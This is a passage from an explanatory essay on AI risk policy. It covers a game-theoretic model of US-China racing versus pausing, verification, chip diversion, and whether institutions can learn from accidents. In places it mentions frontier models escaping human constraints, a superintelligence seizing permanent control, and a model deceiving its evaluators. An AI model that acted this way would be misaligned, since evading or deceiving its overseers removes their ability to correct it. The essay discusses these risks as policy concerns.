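*P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (85%), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* measures how much racing helps. With the numbers above, *C* has to be at least 1.59. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits (*W* = 0.7), the threshold falls to 0.81. A state should pause while its rival races only if *C* is above about 8.9.

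The assumption that a pause removes all the risk is optimistic, and Yampolskiy would reject it. But the result doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. If pausing left a 5% risk and slowed a state down correspondingly less, the threshold would rise only from 1.59 to about 2.

A pause is harder to agree on when one rival is ahead. Suppose the leader would win a straight race 88% of the time. At *C* = 2, the leader should pause whatever the other state does, because it will probably win anyway and so has little reason to take risks. The other state should race, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. It would join the pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, so in this model China may be harder to persuade than the United States.

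### What Washington and Beijing believe

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same value of *C* in their model and leave differing beliefs to future work. But differing beliefs could decide the outcome. If one government thinks *C* is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will race too, even though it would have joined a mutual pause.

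Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the danger are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new national AI safety institutes. Some of this autumn's statements support this claim, including a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

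Trump's position is less clear. In September, after the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slower pace, he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

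Trump's remark about guardrails resembles the *C* = 3 case, in which a state is willing to hold back if its rival does too. It would be unwise to read much more into it, given what he said two weeks later. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't commit China to anything either.

The Chinese and American governments have acted more competitively than their warnings suggest. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. An American rule that took effect in November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Either measure could slow the other side, but neither government has announced a halt to its own frontier development. In the game, widening the gap can also make the weaker state more eager to race.

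Verification, which the paper mentions only in a footnote, could matter as much as beliefs. At *C* = 3, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival is pausing. At *C* = 2, it needs to be about 79% sure. A promise might not convince a suspicious government, but regular inspections of data centres might. No inspection system would catch everything, so it is encouraging that the necessary confidence is well short of certainty.

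The record on tracking chips is discouraging. Chinese companies got around earlier American controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it. A moratorium would require the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on finding such chips, but the American government is currently trying to stop China from getting them.

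### Learning from accidents

Optimists can reply that institutions often look inadequate at first and then improve. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider this a serious objection to predictions of disaster. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all developed standards, regulators and professional habits for managing their hazards, and AI could do the same.

Aviation has become much safer. According to the insurer Allianz, the United States had about 40 fatal accidents for every million departures in 1959. Within ten years it had fewer than two, and the rate has since fallen to around 0.1. Nuclear power improved in a similar way. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl operators around the world formed an association to do the same.

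But most of this learning came from accidents that left nearly all of humanity alive. When an airliner crashes, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can fix every other aircraft of the same type. If a superintelligence took permanent control or killed everyone, nobody would be able to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions can improve and still fall behind, because the technology may be improving faster.

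People can learn from near misses too. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, even though it did not lead to nuclear war. AI has already had some survivable accidents, and WLRN links many of this year's bills to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. These incidents are most useful if the next generation of models fails in similar ways, but a model that can deceive its evaluators could present a problem that no earlier incident had revealed.

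Regulators could try to demand aviation's level of safety before the first disaster. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a system well enough to approve it, and applied it to arguments including Yudkowsky and Soares's. They conclude that going from everyday reliability to aviation's level takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. The first superintelligence would have nothing like aviation's record of past flights to provide that evidence.
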